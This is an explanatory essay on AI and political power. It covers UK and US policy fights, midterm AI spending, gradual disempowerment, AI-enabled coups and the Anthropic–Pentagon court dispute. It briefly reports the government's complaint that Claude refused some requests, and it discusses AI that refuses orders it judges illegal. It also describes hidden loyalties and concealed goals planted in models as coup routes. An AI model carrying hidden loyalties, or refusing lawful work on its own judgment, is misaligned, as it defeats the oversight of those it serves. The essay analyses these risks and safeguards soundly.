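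In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers backed the bill and that the government called it the wrong approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

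Burnham instead told MPs on 30 November that AI was near a tipping point, and promised to seek the Manchester Compact at a G20 summit in November 2027. Anthropic plans to start training its next model ten months before that summit. A national licensing law could come sooner and would apply to companies that sell in Britain, but it wouldn't stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

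### What the public wants

Americans favour more control over AI than their government has imposed. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites this poll and a Pew survey in which Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

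These answers don't settle the training question. Someone who wants safety rules may still oppose a pause, and the Gallup question combined safety with data security. Landes notes that voters approved about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, but mostly out of concern about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. It is also unclear how much AI influenced votes. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, but *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites pre-election polls in which AI ranked low among the issues that decide votes.

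A president acting as a delegate would probably accept some binding rules. A president acting as a trustee might refuse them because he believed losing a race with China would hurt the public more, but he would owe voters that explanation and some evidence for it.

### Industry money in the midterms

AI industry money helped fund both sides of a fight over AI regulation in the 2026 American elections. Each side had a network of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main group.

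| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The Leading the Future network won 85 per cent of its races and Public First won 59 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which counted before the results of two of Leading the Future's races were known. These rates are weak evidence of whose money worked better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 38 of its 48 candidates would have won anyway, its money could have helped only in the other ten races, and it won three of those.

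The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, lost by Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Bores blamed "oligarchs". But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the network that spent more lost. Other spending and the candidates themselves also mattered, and one race isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the adverts.

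Both networks mostly stayed out of close general-election races. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's allies did spend more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in strongly Republican South Carolina, and she lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several Democrats won after campaigning against data centres. But Democrats did well across the country, so the issue may not have decided those races.

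Some of the money also paid for adverts that gave voters little chance to judge what donors wanted. Gold describes an early Leading the Future advert for a Texas candidate that called him a Trump conservative and never mentioned AI, so voters could not tell from it why the AI industry was backing him.

The spending may mainly affect legislators who were never targeted with adverts. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI regulation. If a member of Congress drops a bill because she remembers what happened to Bores, the network has influenced policy without spending anything in her district. Election results can't show this effect, but researchers could look for it by comparing how legislators treat AI bills before and after a well-funded campaign against a colleague.

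Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders support legislation on AI. Trump can veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Until a law passes, American voters can influence whether a company trains a more powerful model only by persuading the company.

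## Whether governments would still need their citizens

Citizens can put pressure on a government without voting. They can strike, withhold taxes or ignore orders, and a government that depends on them has to take that possibility seriously. This dependence gives citizens leverage. If AI did most of the work that people do now, they could lose much of that leverage even if elections continued as before. The argument runs as follows:

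1. Governments heed citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour, military service and everyday cooperation.
2. Advanced AI could supply these.
3. Governments would then need citizens less.
4. Governments would therefore heed citizens less.

| What governments need | How citizens can withhold it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Stop working or refuse to pay | Taxes on automated companies |
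| Labour | Strike | AI agents and robots |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to serve or disobey orders | Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance |
| Everyday cooperation | Ignore rules or protest | Automated enforcement |

The second premise is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robotics stalled, for example, governments would still need nurses, builders and soldiers.

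### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any sudden seizure of power. At present, people keep societies working for them both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, states and cultures can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit way is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

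On one account, competition pushes people out of companies and governments. A company that keeps human managers may lose to a faster rival, and a state that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its neighbours. Each decision to use AI can be sensible in itself. The effects then spread to politics, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying against limits and shaping public opinion. People might still vote, but their votes would have little effect on what happened. In the worst case, they could no longer get enough resources to survive.

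*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful actors such as states and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI produces the income instead, the first reason disappears. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but the government would no longer gain a more productive workforce by funding schools. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies.

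The two accounts differ on who might end up holding power. Kulveit and colleagues think even presidents and chief executives could lose real control, because AI would run their institutions in whatever way helped the institutions compete. Drago and Laine mostly expect a small elite to stay in charge, at least for a while, and neglect everyone else.

Drago and Laine are more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and they want control of AI to be widely spread. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to work mostly as stopgaps, since countries that adopted them could fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

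### When a ruler gives way

Suppose that citizens demand a higher housing benefit and might strike if they don't get it. The ruler cares only about revenue, and concedes if

p × c > k

Here c is the share of revenue that citizens can withdraw, p is the chance that they coordinate well enough to do it, and k is the cost of conceding, also as a share of revenue. If p is 0.3, c is 0.6 and k is 0.10, refusing would cost more on average than conceding, so the ruler concedes:

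0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 > 0.10

If automation cuts c to 0.2, the ruler refuses:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 < 0.10

The ruler would still grant a demand that cost less than 6 per cent of revenue. Citizens would therefore have their most expensive demands refused first, and could keep winning cheaper ones for years.

AI could also change p, the chance that citizens manage to coordinate. After automation, p would have to be above 0.5 for them to win the benefit. AI could raise it by translating between groups, finding a demand that everyone supports, or negotiating on members' behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include tools for cooperation and bargaining among their remedies. But a government could also use AI to identify organisers before a strike, or to create fake personas that persuade people their neighbours won't join. If this pushed p below about 0.17, the ruler would refuse even without automation. It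 is unclear which effect would be larger.

The result also depends on whether AI replaces what citizens contribute or adds to it. Suppose revenue is 100, citizens can withdraw 60 and the higher benefit costs 10. AI companies then pay another 200 in tax, while citizens contribute as much as before. The share of revenue citizens can withdraw falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the cost of the benefit also falls, from 0.1 of revenue to 0.033. The ruler still concedes, because 0.06 is more than 0.033. New wealth doesn't remove citizens' leverage by itself, because they can still withhold as much money as before.

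A ruler who has grown rich may still become less responsive. He can cut taxes, which leaves citizens with less to withhold, or make it harder for them to organise by hiring more police. Some demands also don't become easier to grant as the economy grows, because a ruler who allows a free election could lose his office however large the budget is.

### Taxes, armies and factories

Several accounts of history support the first premise. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that rulers' dependence on their subjects helped make states more inclusive. A ruler who needed money and a motivated army had reason to offer political rights in return. Kulveit and colleagues add that states needed educated workers to compete economically. They think investing in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

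Drago and Laine cite a historical example from research on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons and chariots were affordable only to a small elite, who dominated everyone else. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. AI-controlled weapons could reverse this change if a few people could command an army without soldiers.

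These accounts make the premise plausible, but a government's need for its citizens doesn't by itself produce democracy. The Soviet Union depended on a huge army and industrial workforce and remained a dictatorship. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they could vote in federal elections in 1971. In the model's terms, Soviet citizens could have withdrawn a great deal, but the police made it very hard for them to coordinate.

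### What oil did to autocracies

Oil is a closer comparison to AI because it gives a government income that depends little on most citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers lower taxes and reward their supporters.

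Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this view. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that researchers can't observe, and a badly governed country may rely on oil because nothing else in its economy has grown. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no link between greater reliance on resources and authoritarian government. In many of their tests, resources even seemed to help democracy.

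Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no strong evidence of an oil curse before the 1970s but a pronounced curse from about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant production did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant production from $100 to $500 worth of oil per person, the difference was fivefold.

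They attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts, and their revenues rose sharply. Haber and Menaldo's data combined about 175 years when governments rarely captured this money with about 30 when they did.

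This explanation is persuasive because the curse appears when governments start to receive the income that is supposed to cause it. But other things also changed after 1980. For example, the fall of communism brought democracy to several European countries that happened to have little oil. The study is also about whether autocracies become democracies, so it offers only indirect evidence that AI would weaken existing democracies.

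The oil evidence suggests that it matters who collects the income from AI. A government that taxes AI companies heavily could come to resemble an oil state. If the companies keep most of the money, the government may depend on a few firms instead of on its citizens. A country without such companies could lose tax revenue from wages and receive little in return.

### Democracies that found oil

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, the best-known example, had a stable democracy, capable officials, little corruption and a critical press before it found oil. It now gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil, and its public investment fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

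Norway shows that a democracy can receive a large income from something other than its citizens' work and still serve them. But the Norwegian government gets most of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians as teachers, engineers and soldiers. Its experience can't show what would happen if AI could do those jobs instead.

Oil money doesn't always lead autocrats to neglect people's welfare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine discuss, argue that credible threats of revolt lead some oil-rich autocrats to build welfare states.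 In the model, a credible threat of revolt would correspond to a higher p.

Omanis gained better health care without gaining the power to choose their government. A government that used AI could similarly provide good services while leaving people with little political agency. Drago and Laine also doubt that threats of revolt would keep working, because rulers could use AI to spot opponents early and drones to defeat an uprising. A ruler who had used welfare to prevent unrest could then return to repression.

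### Taxing and owning automated production

An obvious response is for voters to take a share of what AI produces. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson points out that if AI systems receive no wages, the income they generate goes to the people who own capital. He thinks that even if AI systems were paid, governments could easily tax more than half of their income and give it to people. He also suggests giving everyone money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without the state having to redistribute money every year.

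Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution would make people depend more on the state while the state depended less on them. A tenant who loses her housing benefit today can look for work or take extra shifts. If nobody wanted to hire her and the government paid her whole income, it could threaten to stop the payments if she joined a protest.

Investments would give her some protection, but she would still rely on the state to enforce her property rights. In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kulveit adds that it could be hard to choose investments that kept pace with such rapid economic change. Another commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

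Even if everyone owned shares, they wouldn't have the leverage that workers get from being able to stop production by striking. If they sold their shares, production would continue under new owners. Citizens would need enough voting rights to control the companies. A public fund could exercise that control for them, but they would then have to control the fund's managers.

A share in AI production would still be worth having, because seizing people's property is more conspicuous and easier to challenge in court than letting an annual grant lose value through inflation. Citizens would have the best chance of securing that share while the government still needed their work.

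### Elections and courts

Governments also listen to people whose work they don't need. Many pensioners have left the workforce, are too old for military service and receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Politicians still compete for their support because they vote.

The model leaves out this reason to concede. Suppose refusing the higher housing benefit raises the ruler's chance of losing the next election by 20 percentage points, and she values staying in office at half a year's revenue. This adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the expected cost of refusing. After automation, the total is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, which is again more than the 0.10 cost of the benefit. A government that needs its citizens less can therefore still have reason to concede to them, as long as they can remove it from office.

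Democratic governments still respond to pensioners, most of whom no longer work, which suggests that automation would not make governments ignore voters straight away. But pensioners live in states that depend on younger people, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. There is no known case of a democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

Elections and courts also need people to enforce their decisions. Officials have to report election results truthfully, and police and soldiers have to refuse if a defeated president orders them to keep him in power. Kulveit and colleagues count this ability to refuse among the checks that automation could remove. A democracy might therefore survive automating its offices and factories more easily than automating its police and army. It could keep people in the posts where refusal matters most, even if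 AI could do the work more cheaply.

Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives, but expect the incentives to have more influence in the long run, partly because states have to compete with one another. Norway's success suggests that strong institutions can resist these incentives for decades, but not that they could do so after citizens had lost nearly all their economic leverage.

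### Whether a small group would keep power

Davidson agrees that governments could stop serving most citizens, but he thinks this would leave power with a few people instead of disempowering everyone. He doubts that the leaders of the main AI powers and companies would lose control if developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. These leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

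Kulveit replies that holding a position isn't the same as having power. Much of the British government acts in the King's name, but the King decides very little. An AI system that served a ministry's interests could similarly reduce the minister to approving its decisions. If the system instead obeyed the president personally, a republic would start to become a dictatorship.

Another commenter objects that the English monarchy's loss of power looks more like a struggle than a gradual drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution, although later kings gave up some powers without a fight.

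One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that a leader might fail to stop the process because he had knowingly accepted a deal that would make him rich and powerful for a century and then leave everything to his AI. His rivals would have to accept similar deals to keep up with him. Leaders who wanted to cooperate could also fail to agree on how to share the gains.

Davidson's account seems more likely if alignment is solved, because leaders would have strong reasons to protect themselves and capable advisers to help them. The difference matters little to the tenant, who would have no influence over her benefit in either case. It matters more for choosing remedies, because limits on what leaders may do with AI would help if leaders kept control of it but wouldn't be enough if they only approved what AI had decided.

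Davidson also thinks society can wait, because a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and better AI to help solve it. That may be true of technical problems, but waiting is riskier for political ones, because the longer citizens waited, the less leverage they would have to make their government respond.

### Signs that governments need citizens less

Drago and Laine would look at government revenue for signs that states need their citizens less. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway. If taxes on AI companies grew to supply a similar share of revenue in other countries, governments there would depend less on what people earn and spend.

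This measure can mislead, because company tax revenue can also rise when parliament raises the rate or when companies with many workers have a good year. A more useful figure would separately count revenue from production that needs few people. Kulveit and colleagues similarly want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital.

Data on jobs also have limits. According to Kulveit and colleagues, American workers' share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, which gives no sign that the economy as a whole has stopped needing human work. But the share wouldn't reveal a recent loss of jobs among, say, young office workers, and it could stay steady until AI was able to replace people in most occupations. Job losses in one occupation, however, may do little to reduce citizens' leverage if the people affected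 find other work.

Jobs and taxes can show how much a government depends on its citizens, but not whether it acts on what they want. To measure that, researchers would also have to compare what majorities want on many issues with what governments do. Suppose a government used to adopt 50 of every 100 changes that most people supported, and this fell to 30 as its income from AI grew. The fall might still have another cause, such as a recession or a new governing party.

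Andersen and Ross criticised Haber and Menaldo for judging the effect of oil by looking only at countries that had it. A study of AI would likewise need to compare governments that had come to rely on income from AI with similar governments that still relied on their citizens' work. If only the first group became less responsive, the argument would have much stronger support than present data can provide.

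## Preventing a small group from taking power with AI

Citizens could lose their leverage over government gradually, but a small group might also try to take power quickly. Until now, such a group has needed many people to help, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out decrees. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed.

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the force that defends the capital, later testified that his superior had ordered him to have legislators dragged out of the building. Cho told reinforcements heading there to stop before crossing a bridge. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 legislators who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before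 dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

Suppose that a plot needs ten commanders to obey, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is:

0.8¹⁰ = 11 per cent

If a plot needs all ten military units and each commander has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, it has about an 11 per cent chance of winning them all over. If copies of one AI model control the units instead, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance rises to 80 per cent. Dividing the units among three independently built models lowers it to 0.8³, or 51 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is too low for real commanders, because they watch one another and plotters pick the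 ones they trust, but ten people are still harder to win over than one model.

### Three ways AI could remove the safeguard

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. All three factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

One way a small group could take power is through AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. A president could argue that, as commander-in-chief, he should have military AI that obeys him. If its designers told it to follow both the law and the president but didn't specify which takes priority, it might carry out an illegal order. The president might ask for such AI only to reduce delays, with no plan for a coup.

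An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the ministry that bought it while favouring someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal, though only in simple forms that are easy to discover. A ministry that inspects only the finished product might miss a loyalty introduced much earlier in development.

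The third factor is exclusive access. If a few executives in a company or officials in a government project had much better AI than everyone else, they could plan better than their opponents, and parliament and the courts might not know what the AI could do.

Each factor can make the others worse. Executives whose AI workforce obeys only them could hide a loyalty in the next model without any employee noticing, and people with exclusive access to the best AI would be hard to audit.

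### What the proposed safeguards require

Forethought recommends that governments write rules for their own use of AI, including a ban on partisan use and a limit on how much military AI any one person may direct. Developers would put similar rules into their contracts and into documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. But a leader who wants to break a rule may have the power to change it. Parliament could make that harder by putting the rules in a statute.

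A country could apply the limit on military AI by requiring several officials, such as the defence minister, the speaker of parliament and a senior judge, to approve any domestic use of AI-controlled forces in advance. These officials must owe their posts to different people, because a president who could dismiss them all would effectively need only his own approval. Since approvals take time, parliament could exempt defence against a foreign attack, but then someone other than the president would have to confirm that the attack was real.

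Wider access to AI would apply the separation of powers to the technology. Legislatures, courts and opposition parties need staff and models good enough to find flaws in the government's AI plans. They also need a supply of AI that the government can't cut off. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, an American executive agency, agreed to supply Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government. Six months later, on the president's orders, it suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal agencies. A legislature that buys AI through the executive could lose it whenever the president has a dispute with the supplier.

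Access to advanced AI can't be unlimited, since a system that helps the opposition check a defence contract might also help someone attack a power station. Parliament's auditors could have full access under strict security, and opposition parties could have strong models without the most dangerous abilities.

Outside auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need to examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. They would also need AI tools nearly as good as the developer's. Buying from several suppliers also helps, because a hidden loyalty in one company's models would then affect only part of the government's AI.

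Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking power. They reply that the leader couldn't remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. This seems right, and it favours putting the protections in place before any particular leader has a reason to oppose them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

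The safeguard closest to the old one is AI that refuses illegal orders, as Colonel Cho did. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, as the law already does on companies. They think language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so there is no need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined doing.

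The first difficulty is deciding which laws AI agents should obey. O'Keefe and colleagues want a broad set that includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent that obeyed every regulation might refuse to send an ambulance through a red light, but a ban on murder alone would not stop it from helping to close a parliament. The essential laws for preventing coups are those on elections, the sittings of parliament and the use of troops at home.

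Somebody also has to interpret those laws. An agent could follow existing court rulings and, where there were none, predict what a court would decide, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a military AI receives a million orders, ten of them illegal, and refuses nine of the ten but also one in every thousand lawful orders. It will refuse about 1,000 lawful orders along with the nine illegal ones, and in a war some of those mistakes could kill people.

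Armies presume that orders are lawful. American military law makes an exception only for patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime. AI could follow a similar rule. In doubtful cases, if the action was irreversible and could wait an hour, the AI could pause and ask a duty judge. An order to arrest legislators would meet both conditions, but an order to shoot down an incoming missile could not wait.

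Courts may be too slow to help. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon, but the soldiers outside the Assembly had to decide that night whether to obey. So an AI agent would need to know in advance that it must not stop a parliament or court from meeting, whatever legal argument comes with the order.

Captured courts are a harder problem. If a president fills the highest court with allies who approve all his actions, AI that follows the court's rulings will allow them too. But AI that decided for itself when a court had lost its legitimacy would hold a power that nobody had given it. A partial answer is to make the AI's basic rules hard to change, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament and a year's delay. This gives opponents time, but it won't work if parliament is also captured.

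An AI agent that refuses orders could take power away from an elected government if it mistakes a legal order for an illegal one. Refusing an order that really is illegal takes away nothing the government was entitled to. A soldier who disobeys may have to defend her decision before a court martial, but an AI agent can't be tried, so an official would need the authority to review each refusal quickly and reverse it. The agent should also do no more than decline and report, because if it tried to arrest the president, for example, it would be taking power itself.

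Whoever trains the agent to understand the law would also gain influence. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over who sets the limits on AI that a government uses.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or stop a forbidden use. The department gave the company a top-secret clearance while the limits were in force.

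In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

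Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation is dated 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him the next morning that "we are very close here".

The department relied on two procurement laws, which led to two cases. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the other on 25 September. For the appeals court ruling, the table draws on MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

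| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | A designation under a 2010 law, and the orders to agencies and contractors | A designation under a 2018 law |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk | No | Yes, and it didn't need to have a bad motive |
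| Whether the process was fair | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The department, by two votes to one |

The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the Californian decision because it concerned a different law. But the two courts also viewed the technology differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery and that the department tests each new model before using it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited requests from government users that Claude had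 refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. In her view, it wasn't meant for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The appeals ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The request was still pending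 on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a company should limit a government

The government's best argument is that nobody elected Anthropic. The president and Congress, which controls the military's budget, are elected and answer for what the military does. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to check a separate contract before using each system. A supplier could also add limits once the military had come to depend on it. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael said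 Anthropic had earlier offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time to ask for them. Such an arrangement would give a private company a say in military operations.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. The research on coups partly supports this worry, ranking AI executives among the people most able to take power. But every supplier of a model that outsiders can't fully inspect poses that danger. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models, so excluding one company does little to reduce the risk.

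The best argument on the other side is that a government shouldn't obtain unlimited use of AI through a contract. Limiting a contract to "all lawful uses" does little to limit the executive, which decides first what is lawful, often in secret. Many of the laws also date from a time when large-scale surveillance needed large numbers of people. Suppose an agency may lawfully read certain records on 300 million people. If an analyst spent five minutes a year on each person, the work would take 25 million hours, or about 14,000 full-time staff. Parliament may have seen no need to ban such a programme because nobody could afford it. With AI, the agency could run it without changing the law or employing 14,000 people who might object or tell a journalist.

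A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. That makes its refusal to put the two limits in writing harder to understand, though it may have cared more about the precedent than about these uses. A spokesman's statement also wouldn't bind the next administration.

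Both arguments are sound, because they concern different powers. A company that declines to sell doesn't overrule anyone as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from. The government can also refuse to buy a product with limits it dislikes, as Lin accepted. Neither argument justifies forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with the company. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), Anthropic now argues that the appeals ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

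The ruling could also make AI that refuses illegal orders harder to sell. The majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude not to do things the department considered authorised and necessary. A law-following model would refuse such orders whenever it judged them illegal and the department disagreed. A developer that built one might therefore risk the same designation, unless Congress required such refusals.

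Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding what surveillance and which autonomous weapons to allow, regardless of who supplies the AI. The Pentagon could then use the AI for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would have less reason to write its own limits. Until then, Congress will have approved neither Anthropic's two limits nor the Pentagon's demand for unlimited lawful use.

### Doubts about AI-enabled coups

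Some researchers doubt that AI will soon be capable or common enough to replace soldiers and officials. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to spread slowly through organisations, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 weaken this argument in the case of cyberattacks, but they provide little evidence about whether robots could hold a parliament building. As long as a government needs human soldiers to do that, it depends on their cooperation.

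This is a good reason to doubt predictions that such a coup is a few years away. It is a weaker reason to delay safeguards, because some would cause little disruption now. For example, a rule that no single person may command all of a country's military AI would hardly affect an army that has almost none, and nobody yet has much to lose from it.

A different objection is that law-following AI does little to stop elected leaders from weakening the checks on their power one lawful step at a time, because it would carry out each step. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo found in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that this gradual weakening, which is often legal, had become more common since the Cold War, while classic coups had become rarer.

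The objection affects which safeguards should come first more than whether they are needed. Forethought itself expects AI to help leaders who weaken democracy gradually, for example by finding gaps in constitutional protections or replacing reluctant civil servants. Suppose a government wants to harass the opposition's donors through tax audits. Human inspectors might notice the pattern and complain, while an AI system could give an acceptable reason for auditing each donor. If these donors made up 2 per cent of taxpayers but 30 per cent of those audited, outside auditors with access to the records could find this in an afternoon and report it to parliament.
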